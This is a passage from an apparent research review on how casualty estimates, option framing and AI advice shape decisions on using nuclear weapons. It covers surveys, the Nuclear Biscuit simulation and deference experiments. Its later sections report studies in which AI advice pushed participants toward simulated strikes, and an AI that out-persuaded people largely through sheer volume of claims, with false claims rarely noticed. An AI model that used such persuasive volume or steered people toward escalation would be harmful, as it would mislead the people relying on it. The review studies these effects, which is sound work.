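The researchers gave each person a punitiveness score from 0 to 8, with one point for each of eight views, including support for the death penalty, belief in hell and the opinion that some people deserve to suffer. Among people who scored 0 or 1, 10% preferred the strike killing 100,000, compared with 47% of those who scored 5 or more. For the strike killing 2 million, the shares were 8% and 43%.

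A higher estimate of American soldiers' deaths raised support for the smaller strike by similar amounts among the least and most punitive people. When the estimate rose from 100 to 40,000, support rose from 1% to 29% among the least punitive and from 42% to 65% among the most punitive. Each percentage comes from only 60 to 80 people. Still, the results suggest that temperament sets people's baseline support and that a higher estimate adds to it, so choosing a less punitive leader would not remove the estimate's effect.

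Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5% against 20.6%). The gap nearly vanished among highly punitive members of both parties, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that temperament explains most of the gap. This conclusion is hard to establish with this scale because several of its items, including gun rights, abortion and closing the southern border, also divide the parties. More than half of the Democrats scored 0 or 1, compared with only 2% of the Republicans.

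Women supported nuclear use more than men in every version that gave a number of American deaths. Overall, 36% of women and 28% of men preferred the smaller strike, while 32% of women and 23% of men preferred the larger. Women's support was more often slight, and their comments suggest that protecting the soldiers mattered more to them than to men. In the versions without a number, men were more supportive, as the researchers had predicted. But only 27 women and 34 men chose a strike in those versions, so the difference could be due to chance.

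### How much the question matters

Answers about nuclear use depend heavily on how researchers ask. In a survey by UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab, 83% of Americans said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, thinks the data suggest that the taboo against nuclear weapons may be getting stronger. Sagan and Valentino drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their scenario. Both sets of answers can be sincere, because the lab asked about a rule, while Sagan and Valentino asked people to break it to save soldiers who would otherwise die.

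One of the researchers who replicated the 2017 study wrote in an article carried by Iran Daily that majority support for the strike fell dramatically after slight changes to the question's format, and especially when participants first thought about the ethics or legality of attacking civilians. A real briefing would normally include a lawyer's opinion, so the original scenario may overstate how readily people would accept such a strike.

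*Breaking Bad* (2021) reports that asking Americans for their preference about a war crime can worsen their understanding of what the law requires, and that telling them about earlier survey results can increase support for such acts. Participants may infer that an option is respectable because a questionnaire offers it, and a leader may infer the same from a list of strike options. An adviser who mentions that most Americans would approve adds to the pressure to strike.

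Participants in the Iran surveys also read about a strike with no drawbacks for their own side, since it was certain to work and Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons. Other experiments suggest that support falls when the missing consequences are included. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a research summary by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, reports that in surveys from 2018, vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city made people less willing to use them, as did an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation. Much of the effect of the soldiers' toll may therefore depend on participants seeing only one other number.

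The participants had no real responsibility for their choices. They answered online, alone, for a small payment, with no advisers and no deadline. Those in the 14-version survey were also better educated than the country as a whole, and they answered before the real war between the United States and Iran in 2026. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how the public, let alone a president, would respond in a crisis. These limitations matter less for comparisons between versions, because they applied to every version.

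The scenario in the 14-version survey doesn't include an AI system. The estimates come from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a source that most Americans would take seriously. Researchers could attribute the report to an AI by changing only a few words, but they would need more than 4,000 participants to detect an extra effect of 8 percentage points from AI authorship. Such a test requires four versions of the briefing, so each version would need over 1,000 participants, about five times as many as read each version of the Iran story.

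## Simulated launch decisions and experiments with security professionals

After a missile warning, a president would have minutes to decide, with officers waiting for an order. Online surveys about nuclear war don't recreate that pressure, because respondents can take as long as they like. Sharon Weiner, of American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit to study decisions under that kind of pressure. It is named after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes.

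### Inside the Nuclear Biscuit

In *15 minutes to save the world*, a Guardian article, Borger (2021) described playing the president in a simulation. The participant puts on a headset and sits in a simulated Oval Office, where a muted television shows Russian troop movements. A siren sounds, and a military officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles rising from Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about 2 million Americans will die. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer talks about evacuation by helicopter. The siren continues until the participant thinks to order it off, which took Borger several minutes.

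A general then appeared on a screen and warned that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if the president had not decided by the time a clock reached zero. Borger had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left. The military aide opened the briefcase and laid out three options on paper. The first was a limited strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, with an estimated toll of 5 to 15 million. A full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces raised the estimate to between 10 and 25 million. The largest option added the Russian leadership and the industries that sustain its war effort, with an estimated toll of 30 to 45 million.

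Accounts of the simulation differ on whether these figures are deaths or casualties. Borger describes the first and third figures as deaths and the second as casualties. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes the whole range, from 5 to 45 million, as deaths, while *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes the lowest estimate as casualties. If that estimate includes injuries, the smallest strike might kill far fewer than 5 million people.

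None of the options would save the 2 million Americans, because the missiles were already on their way. A launch would use the American missiles before they were lost and might destroy Russian weapons not yet fired, though some of the targeted silos would presumably be empty by then. In the Iran surveys, by contrast, the strike was certain to save a stated number of soldiers. The American death toll in the Biscuit could still give a participant a motive for revenge.

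Borger felt an almost overwhelming pressure to pick one of the three options. One aide asked how he could face the country if he failed to respond. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused a false warning, and nobody could rule it out. He rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to begin only after the first missiles had landed and proved the warning real. The simulation accepted this order, so participants could go beyond the listed options if they thought to. They could not resolve the crisis by phone because Vladimir Putin was never available.

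### How many people launched

Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a project partner. They describe the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. It is not clear from their public descriptions what the experiment varied or how many people took part.

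In December 2021, Kütt told Borger that the great majority had chosen one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles later gave a lower figure in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, reporting that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning might be false. The accounts may differ because Kütt spoke before all the results were in, or because some participants, like Borger, responded without launching immediately. Neither account gives separate results for students and professionals.

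Weiner and Kütt had earlier demonstrated the simulation to a more senior audience at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, where more than 100 officials, diplomats and security experts tried it. The New World's *The brain and the bomb* quotes the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, a colleague of Weiner's, as saying that the vast majority launched and that many did so within five minutes, although they had 15. This is a second-hand account of a demonstration, so it deserves less weight than the 2021 study. If it is accurate, the deadline cannot fully explain the launches, because people who feel short of time would normally use the time they have. Cerf thought the participants saw doing nothing as a failure. Weiner said some of the later participants seemed to pick an option just to end the experience.

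In interviews afterwards, participants said that they had felt uncertain and wished they had known more, but had felt pressed to decide anyway. Weiner concludes that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and institutional habits, and protect military assets before human lives. The script may also have shaped participants' concerns, because the general in the simulation had just told them that they stood to lose the missiles. They might have had different concerns if the general had warned that a mistaken launch would start a war. However, Weiner and Kütt based the script on interviews with former officials, so its emphasis on missiles may well be realistic.

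Weiner and Kütt also argue that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally about an incoming attack. The share of participants who launched doesn't establish this by itself, because someone could launch after careful thought, believing that Russia would attack again if the United States did not respond. It would be better evidence if similar people chose differently for an irrelevant reason, such as the order in which the options appeared. The share who launched also doesn't show whether the casualty estimates restrained anyone. Testing that would require a second group that saw the same three strikes without the estimates.

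In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews that followed, for release in December 2025. They do not appear to have published a full analysis. Other researchers could use the transcripts to count how many participants questioned the warning, how many asked about the number of dead, and how many looked for an option nobody had offered.

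### When not launching is on the list

The three sheets of paper in the Biscuit did not include a no-launch option. Weiner wondered whether people launched partly because nobody had reminded them they could refuse. With Paul Slovic, Astrid Kause, Daniel Post and Kütt, she tested this in a survey experiment. Some participants saw only strikes with different casualty tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch.

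Weiner told Scientific American, in *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, that more people declined to launch when the list included the option not to. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the lowest toll. The study, *Choosing to Use Nuclear Weapons*, was still a manuscript in early 2026, and its percentages do not appear to be public. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, report without giving figures that many people choose not to launch when they see the option, and most retaliate when they don't.

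Weiner argues that people under pressure do not think of a fourth possibility, and that any who had wanted to refuse all along lacked the presence of mind to say so. Another possible explanation is that participants took the list as the rules of the exercise. People are used to picking from the answers a questionnaire provides, and someone who assumes that refusal isn't allowed will choose the smallest strike as the closest option. A president would know that refusing is allowed. The word "most" suggests that some participants did refuse when refusal wasn't listed, but the size of the effect depends on how easy the survey made it to give an unlisted answer.

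A third possibility is that the new entry changed what people thought their advisers would accept. Participants who had considered refusing, but feared looking weak or irresponsible, may have found it easier to refuse once refusal was listed as a proper option. This effect could be just as strong in a president, who has a reputation to protect.

The experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group that sees only the strikes but is first told that they can reject every option. If Weiner is right that people forget they can refuse, or if they think they must choose from the list, this reminder should work about as well as listing refusal as an option. Listing it should work better if people need to see that refusing is respectable.

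A no-launch option probably reduces launches by more than it reduces expected deaths, because people switched to it from the smallest strike. Suppose that 100 people choose among the Biscuit's three strikes, and 50 pick the smallest, 30 the middle one and 20 the largest. If each strike's toll is the midpoint of its range, the average toll is 17.75 million deaths. If 20 of the 50 then switch to not launching, launches fall by 20%, but the average toll falls by only 11%, to 15.75 million.

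If the warning is false, the number of launches matters more than this average suggests, because each person who switches to not launching prevents a nuclear war. Any of the three strikes would start one, and even the smallest would probably bring a Russian reply.

The Iran surveys suggest that listing an explicit alternative to nuclear weapons doesn't cancel the attraction of a strike that looks moderate. Continuing the ground war was always an option, yet support for nuclear use rose by 12 percentage points when the surveys offered a smaller strike alongside a larger one. It may also matter whether the alternative comes with a death toll. In most versions, continuing the ground war meant a stated number of dead soldiers, whereas a bare "do not launch" option has no number attached.

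### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Military advisers often avoid numbers when they describe the chance of success. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal asked Barack Obama for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan, saying they offered "the best prospect for success", but did not estimate how good that prospect was. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood as a percentage. A common justification is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, which tempts leaders to act on weak evidence. If that is right, an AI system that attaches a percentage to every forecast would encourage escalation.

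In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this argument on national security professionals. They recruited 407 students at two advanced military schools, the National War College and Air University. Most were American officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the naval equivalent. A quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and the rest were foreign officers. They also gave the same tasks to about 3,000 members of the public.

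The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some saw every probability in words and others saw numbers. In one version of the rescue, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. Half the readers learned that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other half read 65% and 80%. Both groups also saw estimates of the danger to soldiers and nearby civilians, and learned that the hostages would almost certainly die if the raid failed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported the raid and waiting for more information.

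The numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 people at Air University, who read only this story, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the public sample, numbers reduced support in all three kinds of story.

The evidence from the 208 people at the National War College is weaker. They read all three stories, and across them the numbers lowered support by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. The only clear drop, 0.92 points, was in the version of the hostage story that the Air University group also read. One clear result out of nine comparisons would be weak evidence on its own, but the Air University group showed a drop of nearly the same size. Among officials, then, the study is good evidence that numbers increase caution about one risky rescue, but only suggestive evidence about other decisions.

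Friedman and colleagues also tested whether numbers make leaders give too much weight to their analysts' judgments. If so, a good chance should look better when stated as a number, and a poor chance should look worse. They wrote optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions of each story. Numbers did not raise support in the optimistic versions, and in the public sample they lowered it most in the neutral ones.

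The hostage story suggests a reason. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers get them out, so its chance of success is 65% of 80%, or 52%. Readers given the numbers can calculate this, but readers told "likely" and "very likely" can't, and the two phrases together sound like good odds. Words leave the most room for a hopeful reading when the true odds are close to even.

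However, the researchers turned words into numbers in a way that doesn't match how people use the words. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts and took a figure near the middle of each. In a 1990 review that Friedman and colleagues used elsewhere in their analysis, Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz found that people typically take "likely" to mean about 69%, "very likely" about 85% and "unlikely" about 16%.

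| Estimate in the hostage story | In words | As people usually read the words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages are at the compound | Likely | 69% | 65% |
| Soldiers rescue them, if they are there | Very likely | 85% | 80% |
| Raid succeeds | Not stated | 59% | 52% |
| Raid harms civilians | Unlikely | 16% | 35% |

On these readings, the version with numbers described a worse mission, one less likely to succeed and more than twice as likely to harm civilians. Some of the drop in support may therefore be a sensible response to worse odds rather than to seeing numbers. The researchers left open whether the numbers led people to weigh the risks more carefully or made them reluctant to act on a number. A follow-up study could settle part of this by asking each reader what percentages the words meant to them, then giving those percentages to a matching reader.

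In a real briefing, an analyst who means 35% but writes "unlikely" may leave a leader thinking the probability is 16%. The leader may then approve a raid or strike that they might have rejected had they known what the analyst meant.

### When officials make the estimates

The same study gave more support to another objection to numbers, which concerns the people who produce them. Participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true or would come true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014 or that Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Some answered in percentages and others chose from the seven words.

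The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to a false statement scores 0.64, and someone who gives it 95% scores about 0.90, so confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty.

Officials who answered in percentages had accuracy scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among the public was 11%. Officials' numerical estimates were also more extreme. They averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for estimates in words, and this extra certainty accounted for the loss of accuracy. People who would call something "very likely" apparently tend to start from 100% when asked for a number and come down only a little.

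Scoring the words by the meanings that Mosteller and Youtz reported shrinks the gap among officials from 14% to 6%. The gap also came mostly from the weakest performers, and the better half of the sample showed no clear difference between words and numbers. The problem may therefore respond to training. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved how well they judged uncertainty.

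An overconfident estimate could cancel out the caution that people show when they read numerical estimates. Suppose the evidence justifies an 80% chance that the hostages are at a compound, but an analyst writes 95%. If the soldiers then have an 80% chance of getting them out, the stated chance of success rises from 64% to 76%, and a leader who reads that number carefully will still be misled. Software could be overconfident in the same way, and finding out would require comparing its past estimates with what happened.

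### A risk of acting and a cost of waiting

In these results, numbers seem to make people cautious. At first sight, this contradicts *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, in which support for a nuclear strike rose with the estimate of soldiers' deaths.

Friedman and colleagues tried to keep the facts the same and change only whether they appeared as words or numbers. The Iran surveys mostly varied the facts, such as whether 100 or 40,000 soldiers would be lost, while presenting them in the same format. People can become more willing to strike as expected military losses rise and still be more cautious when they read precise odds than when they read vague ones.

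The estimates also described opposite options in the two stories. In the hostage story, nearly every estimate was about what could go wrong if the soldiers went in. The story stated no risks of waiting, although a real commander would want to know how likely the captors were to move or kill the hostages in the meantime. In the Iran story, the estimated American deaths were those expected from holding back, and the nuclear strike was sure to succeed. A number tends to count against the option it describes, whether that option is to act or to wait.

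The experiment on the al-Qaeda laboratory fits this account, because support for the nuclear attack rose with the conventional attack's stated chance of failure. So a stated chance of failure discourages leaders from choosing the option that may fail, rather than restraining them in general, and it encourages escalation when that option is the less violent one.

In the Iran scenario, 20,000 soldiers will die unless a nuclear strike ends the war, and the strike kills 100,000 civilians. If the strike is certain to work, it kills five civilians for every soldier saved. If it has the same 52% chance of success as the hostage rescue, it saves 10,400 soldiers on average but still kills 100,000 civilians, or nearly ten for each soldier saved. A briefing that states how many soldiers will die without the strike but omits its chance of failure gives only the number that favours the strike.

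Nobody appears to have tested directly whether security professionals give more weight to a harm stated as a number than to one stated in words. A test would need four versions of one scenario, with the risk of acting and the harm from waiting each given either in words or as a number. If numbers carry more weight, support for action should be highest when only the harm from waiting has a number and lowest when only the risk of acting does. If support fell whenever any number appeared, the better explanation would be that security professionals distrust numbers.

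### Do officials decide differently from the public?

Most of the evidence on casualty estimates comes from people who do not make command decisions, which matters only if officials respond differently. In the hostage scenario, the two groups differed little. Numbers lowered support by 0.98 points among the public, 0.92 at the National War College and 0.81 at Air University. The officials were better at judging probabilities, and 98% of them beat random guessing, compared with 81% of the public, but they still tended to give overconfident percentages.

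In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked for the same pattern across 162 cases in which researchers had tested an experimental change on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that scholars had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. He also examined four decades of surveys on foreign policy, where leaders and the public often hold different opinions. He found that much of that gap came from demographic differences, such as elites being more often male and highly educated, and less of it from expertise.

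Kertzer compares how much people's answers shift when the scenario changes, not how willing they are to begin with. Officers might be 15 points less willing than the public to use a nuclear weapon in every version of a scenario, yet their willingness might rise as much as the public's when the expected loss of soldiers rises. The similar shift is what matters for judging whether estimates influence leaders, but predicting what a leader would do depends more on initial willingness, and a survey of the public is a poor guide to that.

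People with military training and the general population can start from similar views on rules about nuclear use. In the UMass Amherst survey, the two groups were about equally likely to reject any further nuclear strike on civilian areas. The military-trained group included veterans as well as serving personnel, and few of them will have worked with nuclear weapons.

War games offer evidence about more senior people. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) draws on declassified records of 26 political-military games in which American officials and officers played out imaginary crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. This is hard to reconcile with surveys about Iran, in which large minorities, and sometimes majorities, favour a nuclear strike. It also seems to conflict with the Munich demonstration, where most of the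 senior participants launched.

The situations were very different. In the Nuclear Biscuit, a participant sits alone with a clock running and missiles apparently on their way. Players in the political-military games worked in teams, usually had more time to argue, and typically had to decide whether to be the first to use a nuclear weapon. In a team, colleagues can object, and someone may ask about consequences that a briefing omits. The survey about Iran also concerns first use, but each participant reads one short article, without colleagues to consult, about a strike that cannot fail. Pauly's results therefore suggest that a group with time to deliberate may be more careful than its members would be alone. The games cannot prove this, because nobody ran the same crisis with individuals. The players also knew that their colleagues were watching, and some may have behaved more cautiously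 than they would have in a real war.

Presidents may be no better prepared than any of these people. Weiner and Kütt told Borger that they had found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter took part in realistic drills of the launch decision. Richard Nixon's 1969 exercise aboard the airborne command post may be another case, depending on what counts as realistic. Other presidents sometimes joined discussions around a table, but more often sent a stand-in. An officer at the National War College may well have spent more time than the president practising decisions under uncertainty.

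Cerf has proposed using AI to make up for this. During their first week in office, a leader would spend half a day making hundreds of choices in simulated crises, and a program would learn from those choices to predict the leader's decisions. In a real crisis, the leader could then ask the program how they would have decided when rested and calm. But practice choices, like choices in a crisis, depend on which options are listed and how the estimates are worded. If the simulations never included a no-launch option, the program would learn to predict that the leader would strike, even though the leader might have preferred not to launch.

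## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice

Cerf's program would help a leader only if the leader followed it when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Researchers test how well people do this by having them answer a question, showing them advice and counting how often they change their answers. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can judge whether each change was sensible.

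### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then read a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The advice was wrong about half the time under both descriptions.

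Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates the advisers' influence, because random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, and in those rounds people had no reason to change. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They measured background with an index that combined quiz answers, exposure to AI and practical experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their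 grasp of it.

Those rates combine right and wrong advice, so a higher rate does not prove that people trusted the AI too much. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, about half of the changes were improvements, no better than chance. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were. Knowing more about AI seems to help people decide when to follow its advice. But few participants were near the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimates for real experts are uncertain.

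### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

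| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after any advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after any advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

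Kahn and colleagues do not explain why their two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers differ. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

The figures for wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how common automation bias was because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six.

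The bottom row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion whenever the AI gave right advice and the participant did not switch, and they conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But their count seems to include participants whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. If each of the 236 cadets completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there would be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The researchers analysed 516, and the AI would have been right in about 258 of these. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 200 of the 258 needed no correction. That leaves about 60 chances to accept good advice, and the cadets switched in about 29.

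By this rough estimate, cadets rejected good advice about half the time when it mattered. Doing so can be deadly in combat, but in most of the 229 cases that the researchers label as aversion, the cadet and the software probably agreed. The similar rates in the two groups also don't show that both were equally reluctant to take advice, because the cadets were more often right to begin with.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more solid. It remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that military training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were all at West Point, in the United States, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The public also answered in 2022, so many of them had probably never used a modern chatbot. And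 55% of the invited cadets did not complete the survey. Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age, surveyed in the same month, would be a better test of whether West Point's training explains the difference.

### How a label changes the same advice

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. These figures use the lower of the two measures, the one that gave 6.5% rather than 14%. Cadets changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser (6.5%) as with a human one (6.1%). In the public sample, neither how well tested the adviser was said to be nor whether it was an AI or a human made a clear difference.

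One sentence about an adviser's testing nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to change an answer, even though the researchers had assigned these descriptions at random and the "well-tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, which is reasonable from the cadets' point of view, since a well-tested system deserves more trust than an unfinished one.

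A stated confidence level therefore works as a frame. Suppose two briefings on a strike against a bunker both give an estimate of 218,000 deaths, but the figure is labeled as the output of an extensively validated model in one and as preliminary in the other. Readers will probably give the first estimate more weight. Unlike the choice between "200 saved" and "400 dead", though, the label can be false. Careful readers are no safer from a false label than careless ones, and may be more easily misled, because the cadets responded to the label more than the public did. The scope of the validation also matters, since a model might have an excellent record of predicting blast damage and no record of predicting how many people would be in the district that day.

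The label had a small effect in the full nine-country sample, where people changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often for an AI labelled well tested than for one labelled still in testing. People deferred most often to the human when the advisers were well tested, but more often to the AI when the advisers were still in testing. The public may assume that even unfinished software is fairly reliable, while an untrained analyst is not.

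### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, an earlier study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), found much higher rates of deference. Participants played the operator of an armed drone, after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for less than a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

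The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds. When it did, the 135 laboratory participants reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time, and the 423 online participants 67.3%. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from about 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants deferred to a human-like figure in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text in 65.1%.

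The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody learned during the exercise whether an answer was right. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it made sense given what they believed. They also deferred mostly when unsure. In the laboratory, those who reversed an identification had been 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs.

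Holbrook and colleagues included no human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague. They also stress that the memory task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The contrast with the cadets is still informative, because participants in the easy aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, while the drone operators had only a fading memory. People seem to defer more when they have less to check the advice against, and a president reading an estimate of deaths has almost nothing to check it against.

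### An AI's warning in a nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to testing a decision about escalation. It puts people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

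One group saw only the indicators. The other two also read a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military material, though the student running the study controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. One of the groups with AI received sensible assessments in all four crises, while the other received one plainly exaggerated warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of an attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

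| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

A reliable record for the AI more than tripled the share of participants who launched, but one earlier failure removed the effect. The AI used the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so they had no reason to think it had secret information. They may still have thought it read the indicators better than they could in under two minutes. This belief may have led some of them to start a simulated nuclear war, though it would have been reasonable after four good assessments.

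The study's percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean that 3, 11 and 4 of them, respectively, launched. With groups this small, the true difference in launch rates between the first two could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and the result comes from a single test crisis.

The bigger weakness is that no group received the same warning from a human. The people who launched had read a probability, a recommendation and a record of success, all from an AI, while the comparison group had read none of these. Any of the three might have had the same effect if it had come from a general. The probability was also only that of an enemy attack, and participants saw no estimate of how many people either side would lose. The study is therefore good evidence that a trusted warning can push people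 towards a nuclear strike, but it cannot show that an AI's warning has more effect than a person's.

### Advice about which deaths to accept

A later experiment, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), did compare an AI with a human on a choice with stated death tolls. It studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an assistant on simulated command tasks. The assistant was a talking robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets chose among five ways to fight an imaginary war. The options ranged from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and the soldiers would live (about 4 million deaths).

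After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. By the end, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and one was less protective.

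The advice contained no new facts, because the cadets had seen the death tolls from the beginning. The assistant only told them which toll to minimise, and nearly half changed a decision about millions of lives. An AI system that ranks options by total deaths does much the same thing without giving advice, since the reader still has to notice that the options could be ranked differently.

The near-identical rates for robots and humans are weaker evidence than they look, because with groups of 41 and 21 the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of 25 points in either direction. It also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked the same hard question three times. The order of the advice never varied either, so the second change could mean that cadets follow the most recent adviser or that they welcomed a reason to return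 to their original belief.

The cadets' explanations suggest that distrusting machines does little to stop people from being swayed by their advice. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others in the robot group made similar remarks. Nobody with a human assistant questioned that person's ability to reason about morals. Yet the robots' advice changed about as many choices as the humans' did. Few cadets said they were just following the advice. They mostly gave reasons of their own, such as keeping deaths as low as possible, which was also the assistant's reason.

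### Can an AI's slant change opinions?

The advisers in these experiments gave a short verdict, but a chatbot can argue at length, and there is strong evidence that it can do so more persuasively than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue with members of the public about British policy. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and stood to win up to £1,000. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser.

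The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

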